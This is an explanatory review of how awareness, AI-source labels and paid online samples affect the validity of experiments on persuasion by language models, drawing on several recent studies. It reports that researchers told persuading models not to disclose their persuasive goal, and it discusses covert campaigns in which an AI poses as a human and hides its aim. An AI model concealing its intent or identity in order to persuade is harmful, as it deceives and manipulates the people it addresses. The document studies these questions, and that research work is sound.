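# Participant awareness, AI disclosure and paid online samples: what they do to the validity of AI persuasion studies

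## How AI persuasion is measured, and what a valid result would mean

AI persuasion is the use of artificial intelligence to change what people believe or intend to do. In current research, the persuader is nearly always a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Most of the evidence comes from survey experiments, in which researchers pay members of an online panel (people registered to take part in studies) to read a message or talk with a chatbot, then measure how far their opinions have moved. These participants have agreed to be studied, often know or guess that their partner is a machine, and have a financial reason to stay. A voter whom a campaign contacts online has not agreed to take part in anything and can close the window without losing a payment. How far results from paid participants apply to such voters is a question of validity.

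### One experiment, step by step

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, reports three experiments on UK adults, run between December 2024 and May 2025. It was posted as a preprint in July 2025 and published in *Science* that December. The experiments used a standard design on an unusually large scale, with 19 language models and 707 political positions.

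The team recruited participants through Prolific, a website that matches researchers with paid participants. The consent form told them that the study might involve conversation with an AI model. They then wrote a few sentences on what they would change about the world, and only those whose answers GPT-4 marked as coherent could continue. Participants also gave their age, education, party and trust in AI, and answered an attention check, a question used only to test whether people are reading.

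Software then drew a political position at random, for example that the UK should reach net zero carbon emissions by 2050 even if food, fuel and housing cost more. The participant rated it on three scales from 0 to 100: whether they supported the policy, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. The researchers reversed the second item to produce a score on which 100 meant full agreement. The participant also explained their view in a text box.

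The researchers then randomly assigned participants to groups. In the first of the three experiments, 75% were in the treatment group and talked with a model instructed to persuade them of the position. Another 5% instead read an AI-written persuasive message of about 200 words. The remaining 20% formed the control group, most of whom chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. In the two later experiments, the control group was 5% of participants, and its topics included cats, dogs, working from home and the iPhone. The researchers' instructions to the persuading models included the line "Do NOT tell the user that your goal is to persuade them."

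Participants had to complete at least two turns to be paid and could continue for up to ten. The persuasive conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards, everyone answered the same three questions again, explained any change of mind, rated the conversation and read a debrief. The researchers waited until the debrief to reveal that they were measuring whether an LLM could persuade people, and to confirm that an AI had written the messages.

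Averaged over all conditions, people who had the persuasive conversation ended 9.4 points closer to the assigned position than the control group did. Among those who had disagreed at the start, the difference was 15.2 points. When Hackenburg and colleagues picked out the most effective combinations of model, training and instructions, the effect rose to 15.9 points overall and 26.1 among initial opponents. A month later, they contacted participants from the first experiment again and found that 36 to 42 per cent of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained.

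The 9.4-point figure is an average across a deliberately varied set of models, so a different selection would have produced a different average. The smallest model, with half a billion parameters, moved people by 1.2 points, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. The strongest unmodified model, the March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved them by 11.8 points.

The paper reports 76,977 participants, but this figure counts participations, which came from 42,357 Prolific accounts. So 34,620 participations, or 45 per cent, were by people who had already taken part in at least one of the experiments. Most of them had presumably read the debrief, so they may have known what the researchers were testing before they began, even though they weren't told in that session.

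### What the control group is for

The persuasive effect is the difference between two groups of people after the conversation. The pre-to-post change is the difference between the same people's answers before and after it. This is a simpler measure but weaker evidence, as the invented numbers below show.

| Group | First rating | Second rating | Pre-to-post change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants, persuasive chat | 50 | 60 | +10 |
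| All participants, chat about cats | 50 | 53 | +3 |
| Initial opponents only, persuasive chat | 30 | 46 | +16 |
| Initial opponents only, chat about cats | 30 | 37 | +7 |

The persuasive effect is 7 points, the difference between the chatbot group's final score of 60 and the control group's 53. The control group talked about cats and still moved by 3 points, perhaps because writing out their reasons made them reconsider, or because they used the scale differently the second time. A researcher without a control group would count those 3 points as persuasion and report an effect of 10.

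The gap between the pre-to-post change and the persuasive effect is wider among initial opponents, because the researcher selected them for their low first rating. Some are firm opponents, but others are lukewarm people who happened to give a lower rating than they usually would. Their second rating will tend to be closer to their usual one even if nobody tries to persuade them, which is called regression to the mean. Here it contributes to a 7-point rise in the control group, so the persuasive effect is 9 points, and the pre-to-post change of 16 points is nearly double that. The pre-to-post change can also understate the effect. If bad news about the policy broke between the two ratings, the control group might fall by 4 points while the persuaded group stayed the same, and the pre-to-post change would be zero despite a real effect of 4 points.

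Random assignment decided who talked about cats, so the two groups should be alike on average in every respect, including those no one thought to measure. The difference between their average ratings after the conversations is therefore a causal estimate, even without the first rating. Hackenburg and colleagues adjust for the first rating statistically to make the estimate more precise.

Subtraction only removes what the two groups share, however. Write $\tau$ for the true effect on opinion, and $b_T$ and $b_C$ for whatever else shifts the answers in the treatment and control groups. Then

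$$\text{measured effect} = \tau + (b_T - b_C).$$

Fatigue with the questionnaire, or a habit of drifting towards the middle of the scale, affects both groups and so cancels out when they are compared. Politeness towards the researchers may not cancel out, because someone who has spent nine minutes hearing the case for net zero can guess which answer the researchers want, while someone who has spent that time on cats has no such clue. This kind of control group therefore offers little protection against a demand effect, a change in answers caused by what participants think the researchers want or expect.

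### Two questions about validity

Internal validity concerns whether the conversation caused the change in the experiment's participants. A randomised experiment can establish beyond reasonable doubt that the conversation changed their answers on the scale, provided that dropout after assignment does not differ much between the groups. It can still leave open whether the conversation persuaded them, since a participant can move a slider without changing their mind.

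Guerdan, Whitehouse and colleagues (2025), in *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge*, define external validity for AI evaluations as the extent to which results generalise from laboratory conditions to real deployment. They study people who rate AI output, but the same reasoning applies to people whom an AI tries to persuade. They distinguish the people and content in the test (the source distribution) from the people and content in real use (the target distribution). If crowdworkers are younger and more educated than the eventual users, statisticians can give more weight to the older and less educated crowdworkers in the sample. Guerdan and colleagues state that this works only if people with the same recorded characteristics would respond alike to the same content in both settings.

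That assumption is a strong one for persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues reweighted their key analyses to match the UK census on age, sex and education, and the results hardly changed. This is reassuring about those three characteristics, but it doesn't show whether someone who accepted a fee to discuss rail fares would respond the same way if the same chatbot contacted them uninvited.

External validity has several dimensions, and a study may do well on one and poorly on another:

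- **People.** The participants were a convenience sample of Prolific users, whereas the target population might be a whole electorate, or the undecided voters in it.
- **Settings.** Hackenburg and colleagues themselves call it unclear how far people would sustain demanding political conversations with an AI outside a survey.
- **Messages.** Here their design is strong, since 707 positions and 19 models leave little room for the worry that one odd topic or one odd chatbot produced the result. The models date from May 2025 at the latest, though, and their successors may persuade differently.
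- **Outcomes.** A rating of a policy is some distance from an action. David Rand, a senior author of this paper and of a companion one on elections in the US, Canada and Poland, made the point about the latter in an AFP report that Vanguard, a Nigerian newspaper, carried: "voting intentions aren't the same as actual votes".

### Sizes and rankings

People draw two kinds of conclusion from these experiments. A level claim is about the size of an effect, such as "this chatbot moves people by 12 points". A comparison claim is about which of two persuaders is stronger. A flaw in a study can invalidate a level claim without affecting a comparison claim.

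In the third experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues measured an effect of 11.76 points for the March 2025 version of GPT-4o and 8.62 points for the August 2024 version. The last two rows below show invented scenarios. In one, every participant who met a persuader added 2 points out of politeness. In the other, half of any effect would vanish outside the study because people pay less attention there.

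| | March 2025 version | August 2024 version | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As measured | 11.76 | 8.62 | 3.14 | 1.36 |
| Without 2 points of politeness | 9.76 | 6.62 | 3.14 | 1.47 |
| With half the effect gone | 5.88 | 4.31 | 1.57 | 1.36 |

In both cases, both claims about absolute effects fail, but the newer version stays ahead. A bias that adds the same amount to each arm preserves the difference in points, while one that multiplies each arm by the same factor preserves the ratio. Hackenburg and colleagues use this kind of reasoning when they write that relative effects should generalise even if absolute ones do not.

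The argument holds only if the bias affects both arms equally, and sometimes it will not. For example, the researchers found that a model was more persuasive when instructed to give facts and evidence than when instructed to tell stories or draw out the participant's feelings. They also concede that the emotional strategies may be at a particular disadvantage if people regard an AI as less empathic. If so, the ranking of strategies depends partly on participants knowing or suspecting that they are talking to a machine, and an AI that passed for a human might get a different ranking.

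Their comparison of formats has a similar weakness, because participants were paid to sit through either one. Under those conditions, a conversation with GPT-4o was 2.9 points more persuasive than a 200-word message. Outside a study, many more people might glance at a short message than would stay for nine minutes of debate. The experiment supports the claim that conversation is more persuasive per person who takes part, but it doesn't show that a campaign would do better with chatbots than with leaflets.

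### Four things a participant may know

Discussions of these studies often treat several kinds of awareness as one. A participant may know that their conversation partner is an AI, that it has been set up to persuade them, or that they are in a study. They may also know, or believe they know, what result the researchers expect.

The examples below show how the four can differ. The first describes a first-time participant in the experiment above, and the rest are hypothetical. Each entry records what people have been told.

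| Situation | Partner is an AI | Partner means to persuade | This is a study | What researchers expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues | Told that it might be | No | Yes | No |
| A shop's chatbot, labelled as such, that recommends products | Yes | No | No | No |
| A survey with an essay "from a campaign group", which an AI in fact wrote | No | Yes | Yes | No |
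| A survey whose introduction predicts that people soften their views when they explain them to a stranger | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A political party's chatbot, labelled as such, that asks for votes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| An AI account that argues on a public forum under a human name | No | No | No | No |

A study can reveal any of the four and withhold the rest, except that participants can't know what the researchers expect without knowing that there are researchers. Intent and expectation are the easiest two to confuse. A participant who learns that the chatbot has instructions to persuade still has to guess what the researchers expect. They might infer that the researchers hope it will succeed, or just as easily that the study is testing whether people can resist.

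Participants may also know more than researchers tell them. Hackenburg and colleagues did not disclose the persuasive aim, but participants could infer a good deal from a partner that argued for one side over seven turns. In two of the three experiments, they asked participants afterwards which side the messages had taken. They did not ask whether participants had noticed an attempt to change their minds, so the share who noticed is unknown. News reports can also describe the disclosure imprecisely. According to the AFP report in Vanguard, the researchers on the two papers warned participants in advance that they would be speaking with AI, but this consent form used the less definite "may".

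### Which way each condition should push

Whether a study overstates or understates the effect of AI persuasion depends on the real-world situation its result is compared with. Suppose that situation is a covert campaign, in which an AI poses as an ordinary person, hides its aim and addresses people who are going about their day. The conditions of a typical paid study should then distort the measured effect roughly as follows. These are all hypotheses, and most of the distortions could plausibly go in the opposite direction.

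| Condition in the study | Why it might matter | Expected bias |
|---|---|---|
| Participants know the partner is an AI | They discount a machine's arguments, unless they think it better informed or more neutral than a person | Effect too small |
| They know it means to persuade | They put up their guard and argue back | Effect too small |
| They know they are being studied | They oblige the researchers, or take more care than usual over what they read | Effect too large |
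| Some do not pay attention | Arguments cannot move people who have not read them | Effect too small |
| The panel differs from the target population | The missing people may be easier or harder to persuade | Either way |
| The setting is artificial | The fee secures attention, no opponent answers back, and the second rating follows at once | Effect too large |

The signs in the table change if a study is meant to estimate a different effect. If the question is what a political party's openly labelled chatbot could do, participants should know they are talking to a persuasive AI, and hiding this from them would introduce an error. We also can't assume that biases with opposite signs cancel out, because the reasoning behind the table gives their direction but not their size, and one large bias could outweigh all the others.

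## Knowing that the author or partner is an AI

Researchers have given participants AI-written arguments attributed to different sources to test whether people discount what an AI tells them. One experiment on written messages and one on conversations found no clear difference. A third, published in August 2026, found that people changed their views nearly twice as much when they thought they were talking to a human, but a fourth found the opposite.

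### True, stated and believed source

The true source of a message is whoever or whatever wrote it. The stated source is what researchers tell participants about its origin, which may be false, vague or nothing at all. The believed source is who or what participants think wrote it. This belief depends on the message as well as the label, since an essay can sound machine-made regardless of its label.

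Researchers can assign the true source and the stated source separately. A contest between AI and human persuaders, such as the one in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), varies the true source, so the argument changes too. A labelling experiment keeps the argument the same and varies only the stated source. Researchers can also label the source falsely. In an experiment on perceptual judgements in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, they told people who were working with a biased AI that their partner was another participant. These people's own bias still grew, from 50.5% in the first block of trials to 55.28% in the last, so the AI's answers influenced them even under a human label.

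Researchers can randomize what they tell participants but not what participants believe, so they can only check afterwards how many believed the statement.

### Why guesses are weak evidence

Some studies ask participants what they thought they were talking to, instead of randomly assigning a statement about it. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, recruited 900 people for structured online debates of about ten minutes against either GPT-4 or another participant, then asked them which they had faced. Those who had debated GPT-4 guessed correctly about three times in four, while those who had debated a human did no better than chance.

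Participants who believed their opponent was an AI had 37.4% higher odds of ending up in greater agreement with it (95% confidence interval 3% to 83%). If 40 in 100 of those who guessed "human" reached some level of agreement, about 48 in 100 of those who guessed "AI" would have done so.

Because participants guessed after the debate whether their opponent was an AI, Salvi and colleagues warn against concluding that people yield more easily to machines. Participants who thought they faced an AI may have found it less embarrassing to concede. Or participants who had just changed their minds may have decided that only a machine could have argued so well. The quality of the arguments might also have caused both the guess and the change of mind.

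The invented numbers below show how the last of these could happen. Strong arguments persuade 60% of people and weak ones 30%, whatever they believe about the opponent. Strong arguments also make people more likely to guess that the opponent is an AI.

| | Guessed "AI" | Guessed "human" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people who met strong arguments | 70, of whom 42 persuaded | 30, of whom 18 persuaded |
| 100 people who met weak arguments | 40, of whom 12 persuaded | 60, of whom 18 persuaded |
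| Everyone | 110, of whom 54 persuaded (49%) | 90, of whom 36 persuaded (40%) |

The belief has no effect in this example, yet the odds of persuasion are 45% higher among people who guessed "AI", a bigger gap than in the real data.

Assigning the label at random solves this problem, because both groups then meet equally good arguments on average. What the comparison gives is the effect of the statement, however, and some people won't believe it. Write $\beta$ for the difference it makes to believe in a human source rather than an AI, $p_H$ for the share who believe in a human when told so, and $p_A$ for the share who believe in a human despite being told it is an AI. Then

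$$\text{difference between labels} = (p_H - p_A)\,\beta.$$

If only half of one group believes its label, the experiment shows at most half of the effect of belief. The formula also assumes that the label affects people only by changing whether they think the author is a human or a machine. A label that says "expert" is less likely to meet that assumption, because it also makes a claim about competence.

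### Labels on written messages

*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test for text. The researchers asked 1,601 Americans to read a message in favour of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. An AI wrote all the messages, but the researchers randomly attributed each participant's message to an "expert AI model" trained in US policy, to a human policy expert, or to nobody.

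Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025), in a preprint with the same title, describe the procedure more fully. They recruited participants from Prolific in July 2024 for what they called a public opinion survey. GPT-4o wrote one message per policy, using evidence and expert endorsements, and the researchers corrected its factual errors. They picked policies that few people had strong views on, so that the messages would have some persuasive effect that a label could reduce.

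Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on the 0–100 scale. Every group read a persuasive message, so this figure is only a change from before to after reading. The labels were randomly assigned, so the comparison between them is still causal. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than people who saw the human label (interval: 2.89 less to 0.80 more). Compared with no label, the AI label made a difference of 0.11 points (−1.73 to 1.96). Neither difference was statistically significant.

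This makes a large effect of the label unlikely, but a moderate one is still possible. A loss of 2.89 points would be 30% of the average shift. Gallegos and colleagues planned the sample to detect a difference of 3 points and acknowledge that they could have missed a smaller one. Among older participants, the AI label did worse than the human one, with an estimate of −3.13 points. The researchers found no such effect for party, education, knowledge of the policy or experience with AI.

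Disbelief in the labels can't explain the result. Across the two labelled groups, 92.0% of participants believed what they had read about the author (94.6% with the AI label and 89.3% with the human one). Correcting for disbelief with the formula above increases the estimated difference only from 1.04 to about 1.2 points. When the researchers dropped the people who did not believe their label, the difference was 1.82 points, with an interval that just included zero (−3.74 to 0.10). That analysis is less reliable because it removed 57 people from the human-label group and 29 from the AI-label group, so the remaining groups are no longer a purely random split.

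The wording of the labels limits how far the result generalizes. The labels described both named sources as experts, so the experiment compares an expert AI with a human expert. It provides less evidence about a plain "AI-generated" tag and none about a message from a neighbour.

### Rating an argument and being moved by it

Other researchers have found that an AI label makes a message much less persuasive. In *Persuasiveness of arguments with AI-source labels*, Teigen, Madsen and colleagues (2024) attributed AI-written arguments to an AI, an AI trained on specialist data, an average UK citizen or a human professional. An argument for an invented stomach drug scored an average of 55.8 out of 100 when attributed to the plain AI, 71.2 when attributed to the citizen and 76.8 when attributed to a doctor. It scored 57.3 when attributed to an AI trained on medical data, which was not significantly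 better than the plain AI.

The 15-point gap does not necessarily contradict Gallegos and colleagues, because the two teams measured different things. Teigen and colleagues asked their 199 participants to predict someone else's reaction. They showed them a dialogue in which a fictional man called Robert reads the argument, and asked how likely he was to take the drug. Many people assume that others distrust AI, so participants could have given Robert a low score even if they found the argument quite convincing themselves.

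Even readers' ratings of their own reading experience do not measure opinion change. A reader might call an essay untrustworthy because a machine wrote it, yet still learn a new fact from it and change their view slightly. The review *Generative AI, Health Misinformation, and Medical Deepfakes* describes work by Ji and Zhang in which participants judged AI-written corrections of health misinformation stronger than human ones in logic and emotional appeal, but weaker in source credibility. In that work, an "AI-written" label lowered persuasiveness, and good arguments partly offset this.

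The distinction between ratings and opinions doesn't fully explain the gap between the studies, though. Gallegos and colleagues also asked participants how accurate the message was and whether they would share it, and the labels made no significant difference to those answers either. Some of the gap probably comes from Teigen and colleagues' unusual question and their choice of a drug that people would rather hear about from a doctor.

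Labels do seem to change beliefs when the AI-generated content is an image. In the two experiments in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels on AI-generated pictures in social media posts reduced belief in the pictures' implied claims by 0.21 and 0.25 standard deviations. This makes sense because a photograph is evidence of an event only if a camera took it, so a label that identifies it as synthetic removes that evidence. A label doesn't do the same to a written argument, such as one for importing cheaper drugs, because the argument is just as good or bad whoever wrote it.

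Participants may also miss or forget a label saying that a text was written by AI. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave short nutrition texts by ChatGPT to 774 German adults from an online panel, chosen to match the population in age, gender and education. For 383 of them, the researchers added the line "Note: This text was written by ChatGPT, an artificial intelligence" under the text. Although all 383 had passed two attention checks, only 41.5% said yes when asked later whether the text had named its author, and only 135 (35%) could say that it was ChatGPT or an AI. Some may have forgotten the line, since the question came after they had given their ratings and drafted a message to a friend.

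Trustworthiness averaged 5.21 out of 7 with the note and 5.38 without it, which was not a significant difference, and ratings of interest, comprehension and intention to act hardly differed. Because so many people were unaware of the note, these results mostly show the effect of a disclosure that is easy to miss. König and colleagues therefore also compared participants who had noticed the AI with those who hadn't, and found that those who had noticed were less willing to share the text (3.34 against 3.83 out of 7). This comparison has the same flaw as the guesses in the GPT-4 debates, because participants who identified the AI were better educated and knew more about nutrition, which could itself make them less willing to share a short text about diets.

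### Labels on conversations

Knowing that the source is an AI might matter more in a chat than in an essay, because people reply to a chatbot and may care how they come across to it. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) tested this with GPT-4o. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed or, if they had none, another belief that most experts would reject, and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. The model then argued against the belief over two rounds. The researchers randomly varied whether they introduced the model as an AI or as an "expert", and whether it wrote in a neutral or a more human style.

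Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by 10 points, or 11.81% of its starting level. The PsyPost news article *AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracies* (Dolan, 2025) reports this as about 12 percentage points. Confidence in the other beliefs fell by 5 points. These are also pre-to-post changes, and some of the drop may be regression to the mean because Boissin and colleagues excluded anyone who started below 50. Neither the label nor the style significantly affected the drop.

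The researchers also report a Bayes factor, a measure of how much better one statistical model predicts the data than another, of about 518,000 in favour of no effect. It compares a model with neither label nor style against one that contains both and all their interactions, six extra terms. Spread evenly, that is equivalent to a factor of about nine for each term, multiplied together, which is decent evidence against a label effect but far from proof.

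The "expert" label was also weak. The researchers never said the expert was human. Judging by what participants in this group wrote at the end, 45% clearly thought they had talked to a person and 21% suspected an AI. The other 34% wrote too little to tell. The table below shows how much of a 5-point effect of belief would have shown up as a difference between the labels, assuming everyone in the AI group believed their label.

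| What the unclear 34% thought | Share of the "expert" group who believed in a human | Visible part of a 5-point effect |
|---|---|---|
| All suspected an AI | 45% | 2.3 points |
| Divided like those who gave clear answers | 68% | 3.4 points |
| All believed in a human | 79% | 4.0 points |

The experiment can't exclude an effect of belief half as large as the 10-point fall itself. The paper's estimate of the difference between conspiracy theories and other beliefs has a margin of about 2.4 points either way. The margin for the labels should be much the same, because they divided the same 955 people into two groups of presumably similar size. As the p-value was above 0.25, the estimated label difference must have been below about 1.4 points, and the interval around it can't have extended much beyond 3.8. Corrected for the middle row of the table, 3.8 points corresponds to an effect of belief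 of about 5.6 points. This is the largest effect compatible with the data, and the most likely value is much smaller.

More people also dropped out of the expert condition (47.5%) than out of the AI condition (42.7%). If sceptics left when an unseen "expert" contradicted them, their absence would make the expert look more persuasive. Boissin and colleagues repeated the analysis assuming that nobody who left had changed their mind, and still found no significant effect.

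*Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026) used much the same procedure but got a different result. The researchers recruited people in the US and UK with negative attitudes to the COVID-19 vaccine, and had Claude Sonnet 4 argue over three rounds against a conspiracy theory each person had described. They made the human label far more elaborate, introducing the partner as a communication student, a journalist or a trainee social worker, with a backstory, typing delays, occasional spelling mistakes and office hours. A control group chatted about the fire department.

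Compared with that control group, people who knew they were talking to an AI lost 7.88 points of confidence in their theory, and people who thought they were talking to a human lost 13.76. The difference of 5.88 points (2.58 to 9.17) surprised the researchers, who had predicted that the AI label would work better because vaccine sceptics would find a machine more neutral and less threatening to their pride. Participants instead rated the supposed human as more neutral and less threatening.

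However, Ballot and colleagues removed 87 people from the human-label condition for doubting that their partner was human. The paper's figures imply that about 182 remained, so the researchers excluded roughly a third of the group. They removed nobody from the AI-label group for a comparable reason. The remaining participants in the human-label group may have been more trusting in general, which might have made them easier to persuade under any label. The researchers raise this concern themselves, and found that the excluded people had similar ages, education and starting beliefs, but a different gender balance.

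We can estimate how much the result depends on the exclusion by including the 87 excluded participants. If they had lost as much confidence as people in the AI-label group did, the difference between the labels would shrink from 5.88 to about 4.0 points. If their confidence hadn't changed, perhaps because the deception annoyed them, the difference would be 1.7 points. The 4.0-point estimate is only slightly above the largest difference consistent with Boissin and colleagues' data, so the two experiments conflict less than their titles suggest.

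Geoff Tomaino and S. Jung reached the opposite conclusion from Ballot and colleagues in a set of studies in the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*. As *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes, participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether morning or evening is the better time to exercise. The researchers told participants that their partner was either an AI chatbot or another participant, but in both cases a language model argued against the participant's initial view. Participants who thought their partner was an AI argued back less and were more persuaded.

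The proposed reason is that people see no point in arguing with a machine. In pilot studies, participants rated AI as harder to persuade than a person, and many explained that it has no real opinions or that its position is hard-coded. People who don't bother to defend their view come up with fewer reasons to keep it. Tomaino reports the direction of these effects but not their size, so we can't compare them in points with the other experiments. Because the label was randomly assigned, the results support the claim that the AI label caused both less arguing and more persuasion. They don't establish that arguing less led to more persuasion, since participants who are already being persuaded also have less to object to.

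### Why the results disagree

| Experiment | Subject | Human alternative to the AI label | Result with the AI label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallegos and colleagues | Little-known policies | Policy expert | About the same |
| Boissin and colleagues | Conspiracy theories and other dubious beliefs | "Expert", not explicitly human | About the same |
| Ballot and colleagues | COVID-19 conspiracy theories | Student, journalist or trainee social worker | Less persuasion |
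| Tomaino and Jung | Everyday opinions | Another participant | More persuasion |

The subject probably matters most. Someone who has turned against a vaccine has a personal stake in the answer and may wonder whose interests a chatbot serves. Hardly anyone suspects an agenda behind advice to exercise in the evening. Ballot and colleagues suggest this explanation, and add that the public may have become warier of chatbots since the earlier experiments. If so, any result in this area would go out of date.

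The choice of human may also explain why the results differ, but it fits them less well. The two experiments that used experts found no difference between the labels, though one would expect human labels to help most there, because an expert should carry more authority than a student or a fellow participant. An expert's authority may have cancelled out a tendency to go easier on machines, but none of these experiments varied expertise separately to check.

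Tomaino's explanation about arguing back could apply only where people can reply. It predicts no effect for a written message, which fits the null result of Gallegos and colleagues, and little effect in a chat of two rounds. But Ballot and colleagues, whose participants had three rounds, found no significant difference in counterarguing, and their estimate was higher under the AI label. They asked participants afterwards how much they had disagreed in their heads and looked for flaws, which is not quite the same as measuring what people type. Committed vaccine sceptics may also argue silently whether they think their partner is a human or an AI.

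The timing of the measurement weakens their explanation that people find humans more neutral. They measured perceived neutrality after the conversation, and people who have just been persuaded are more likely to call their partner fair-minded.

Older evidence points towards small differences on average. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises a meta-analysis by Huang and Wang of 121 randomised experiments with 53,977 participants. AI and human communicators were equally effective at changing perceptions, attitudes and behaviour, but AI was less effective at changing intentions. The meta-analysis dates from 2023, so it provides little evidence about current chatbots. The average could also be near zero because labels helped in some settings and hurt in others.

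On present evidence, an AI label leaves most of the persuasive effect intact. Even in the experiment where the label weakened persuasion most, a partner identified as an AI reduced belief by 7.88 points compared with a control conversation. Whether the label raises or lowers the effect by a few points seems to depend on the topic and on who the human alternative is. Esther Boissin was similarly cautious about her own null result, telling Dolan that it "does not mean that source effects never matter". Her team plans to test AI partners that people distrust or regard as adversaries.

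### Studies without a label, and campaigns under a false name

In many persuasion experiments, participants are told nothing about the source, or only that it might be an AI, so their beliefs about it vary. In the no-label group of the policy experiment, 39% thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People seem to recognise an AI more often in conversation, judging by the debates, where three in four participants identified GPT-4. Newer models may be harder to identify.

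The result of an unlabelled study is therefore an average over people who believe different things. Suppose that three quarters of participants take the partner for an AI, and that belief matters as much as it did for Ballot and colleagues. The study would then measure

$$0.75 \times 7.88 + 0.25 \times 13.76 = 9.35 \text{ points},$$

where a campaign that everyone took for human would achieve 13.76. The study would miss about a third of the effect. If Boissin and colleagues' estimate is nearer the truth, it would miss almost nothing, and if Tomaino's studies are the better guide, it would overstate what the campaign could do. Asking participants what they thought they were talking to would at least tell readers how mixed the beliefs were. It should come after the opinion questions, because asking earlier would itself plant the suspicion.

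None of these labels closely imitates a covert campaign. An operator who hides an AI behind a human account is more likely to present it as an ordinary person, perhaps a fellow parent or a veteran, or as a regular in the group where the argument takes place, than as a policy expert. Researchers have already tried such AI accounts on Reddit. People may listen to such a person because they like them or share an identity with them, and disagreeing can have social consequences. These influences are absent when a survey presents a stranger as an "expert". The journalist and fellow participant labels are closer to a covert campaign, but participants still met the supposed person only once, in private, with no shared history and no social consequences for disagreeing.

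A false identity also changes what the AI can say. An account that claims to be a nurse can describe patients who refused a vaccine, but the story works as testimony only if readers believe she exists. Labelling experiments cannot measure this effect because they use the same message under every label. Gallegos and colleagues note that their messages relied on evidence and logic, which may persuade regardless of author, and that labels could matter more for personal, human-sounding appeals. The experiments may therefore understate the advantage of posing as a person, even if their estimates for factual arguments are right.

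The AI-label groups are the relevant evidence for an AI that discloses what it is. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI, unless it is obvious, so a lawful party chatbot in the EU will normally talk to voters who know that it is an AI. They will also know which party it belongs to, which may matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that a chatbot changed fewer minds when people perceived it as politically biased. People given the stronger of two warnings also rated it as less persuasive, by 0.31 standard deviations, and their trust in AI chatbots in general fell by 0.10.

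## Knowing that the partner wants to persuade

People who know that their partner is an AI may still not know what it is trying to do, since a political party and a public library could put the same AI label on their chatbots. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) found that an AI label made no difference to how far participants' opinions moved, but a notice that the chatbot had instructions to persuade them cut the movement roughly in half.

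Psychologists use the term "forewarning" for any advance notice that a message is meant to influence its recipient. They have studied forewarnings since the early 1960s, and their experiments suggest when one should work and when it might backfire.

### Why a warning might produce resistance

One explanation is that warned people think of reasons for their own view, and objections to the one they expect to hear, before the message begins. This is called anticipatory counterarguing. In two experiments from 1977, Richard Petty and John Cacioppo warned participants about a coming message and had them write down their thoughts before it arrived. Wood and Quinn (2003), in *Forewarned and Forearmed?*, calculate that these participants ended up about 0.75 standard deviations further from the message's position than people who had received neither the warning nor the message.

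Another explanation is reactance, which Brehm proposed in 1966. On this theory, people value their freedom to hold an opinion, and an announcement that someone intends to change that opinion threatens their freedom. They restore it by keeping the opinion. This takes no thought about the topic, so a statement of intent alone should produce resistance, and more of it than a notice that gives only the topic and the position to be argued.

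The persuasion knowledge model, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright published in 1994, comes from consumer research. Persuasion knowledge is a person's recognition that someone is trying to persuade them, and their beliefs about how such attempts work. Someone who recognises a sales technique can discount it. If this is right, a disclosure should matter most when it reveals an aim that people had not noticed, and hardly at all when the aim is already obvious.

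### What the older experiments found

Wood and Quinn carried out two meta-analyses of experiments from the 1960s to the 1990s in which the messages opposed the participants' views. One covers opinions measured after the message, and the other opinions measured after participants were warned about the message but before they received it. The two analyses found effects in opposite directions.

Warned people moved less toward the message's position than unwarned people who received the same message, by an average of 0.38 standard deviations over 17 experiments (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.48). The message still had some effect on warned people. They ended up 0.21 standard deviations closer to its position than people who received neither warning nor message, in the seven experiments that included such a group.

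The content of the warning made little difference. Resistance averaged 0.45 standard deviations when the warning gave only the intent to persuade, 0.42 when it gave only the topic and position, and 0.39 when it gave all three. This doesn't fit well with reactance theory, which predicts more resistance when people learn of the intent. Wood and Quinn don't rule the theory out, because few of the original experiments checked whether participants felt their freedom was under threat.

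The effect of warnings depended much more on whether people had a reason and an opportunity to think about the topic. Most of the experiments that varied the reason told students about a new university rule that would start either immediately or years later. Warnings reduced persuasion by 0.92 standard deviations when the topic affected people soon, and by 0.01 when it didn't. They had no significant effect when a task distracted participants between the warning and the message. Both results fit the explanation that warned people counterargue, since counterarguing takes effort.

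Before they received the message, however, warned participants moved towards the position they expected to hear, by an average of 0.37 standard deviations over 20 experiments. The shift was largest when the warning made the message sound hard to resist. It averaged 0.71 when the source was an expert and about zero when it was a peer. It reached 0.88 when participants learned that earlier audiences had found the message persuasive. Wood and Quinn favour the explanation that people agree in advance to avoid feeling gullible later. When the topic would soon affect them, participants instead moved away from the expected position, by 0.31.

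This early agreement does not seem to last. It disappeared when experimenters announced that they had cancelled the message. In a 1965 experiment by McGuire and Millman, warned participants leaned towards the message before they read it, but afterwards held the same opinions as people who had read it without a warning.

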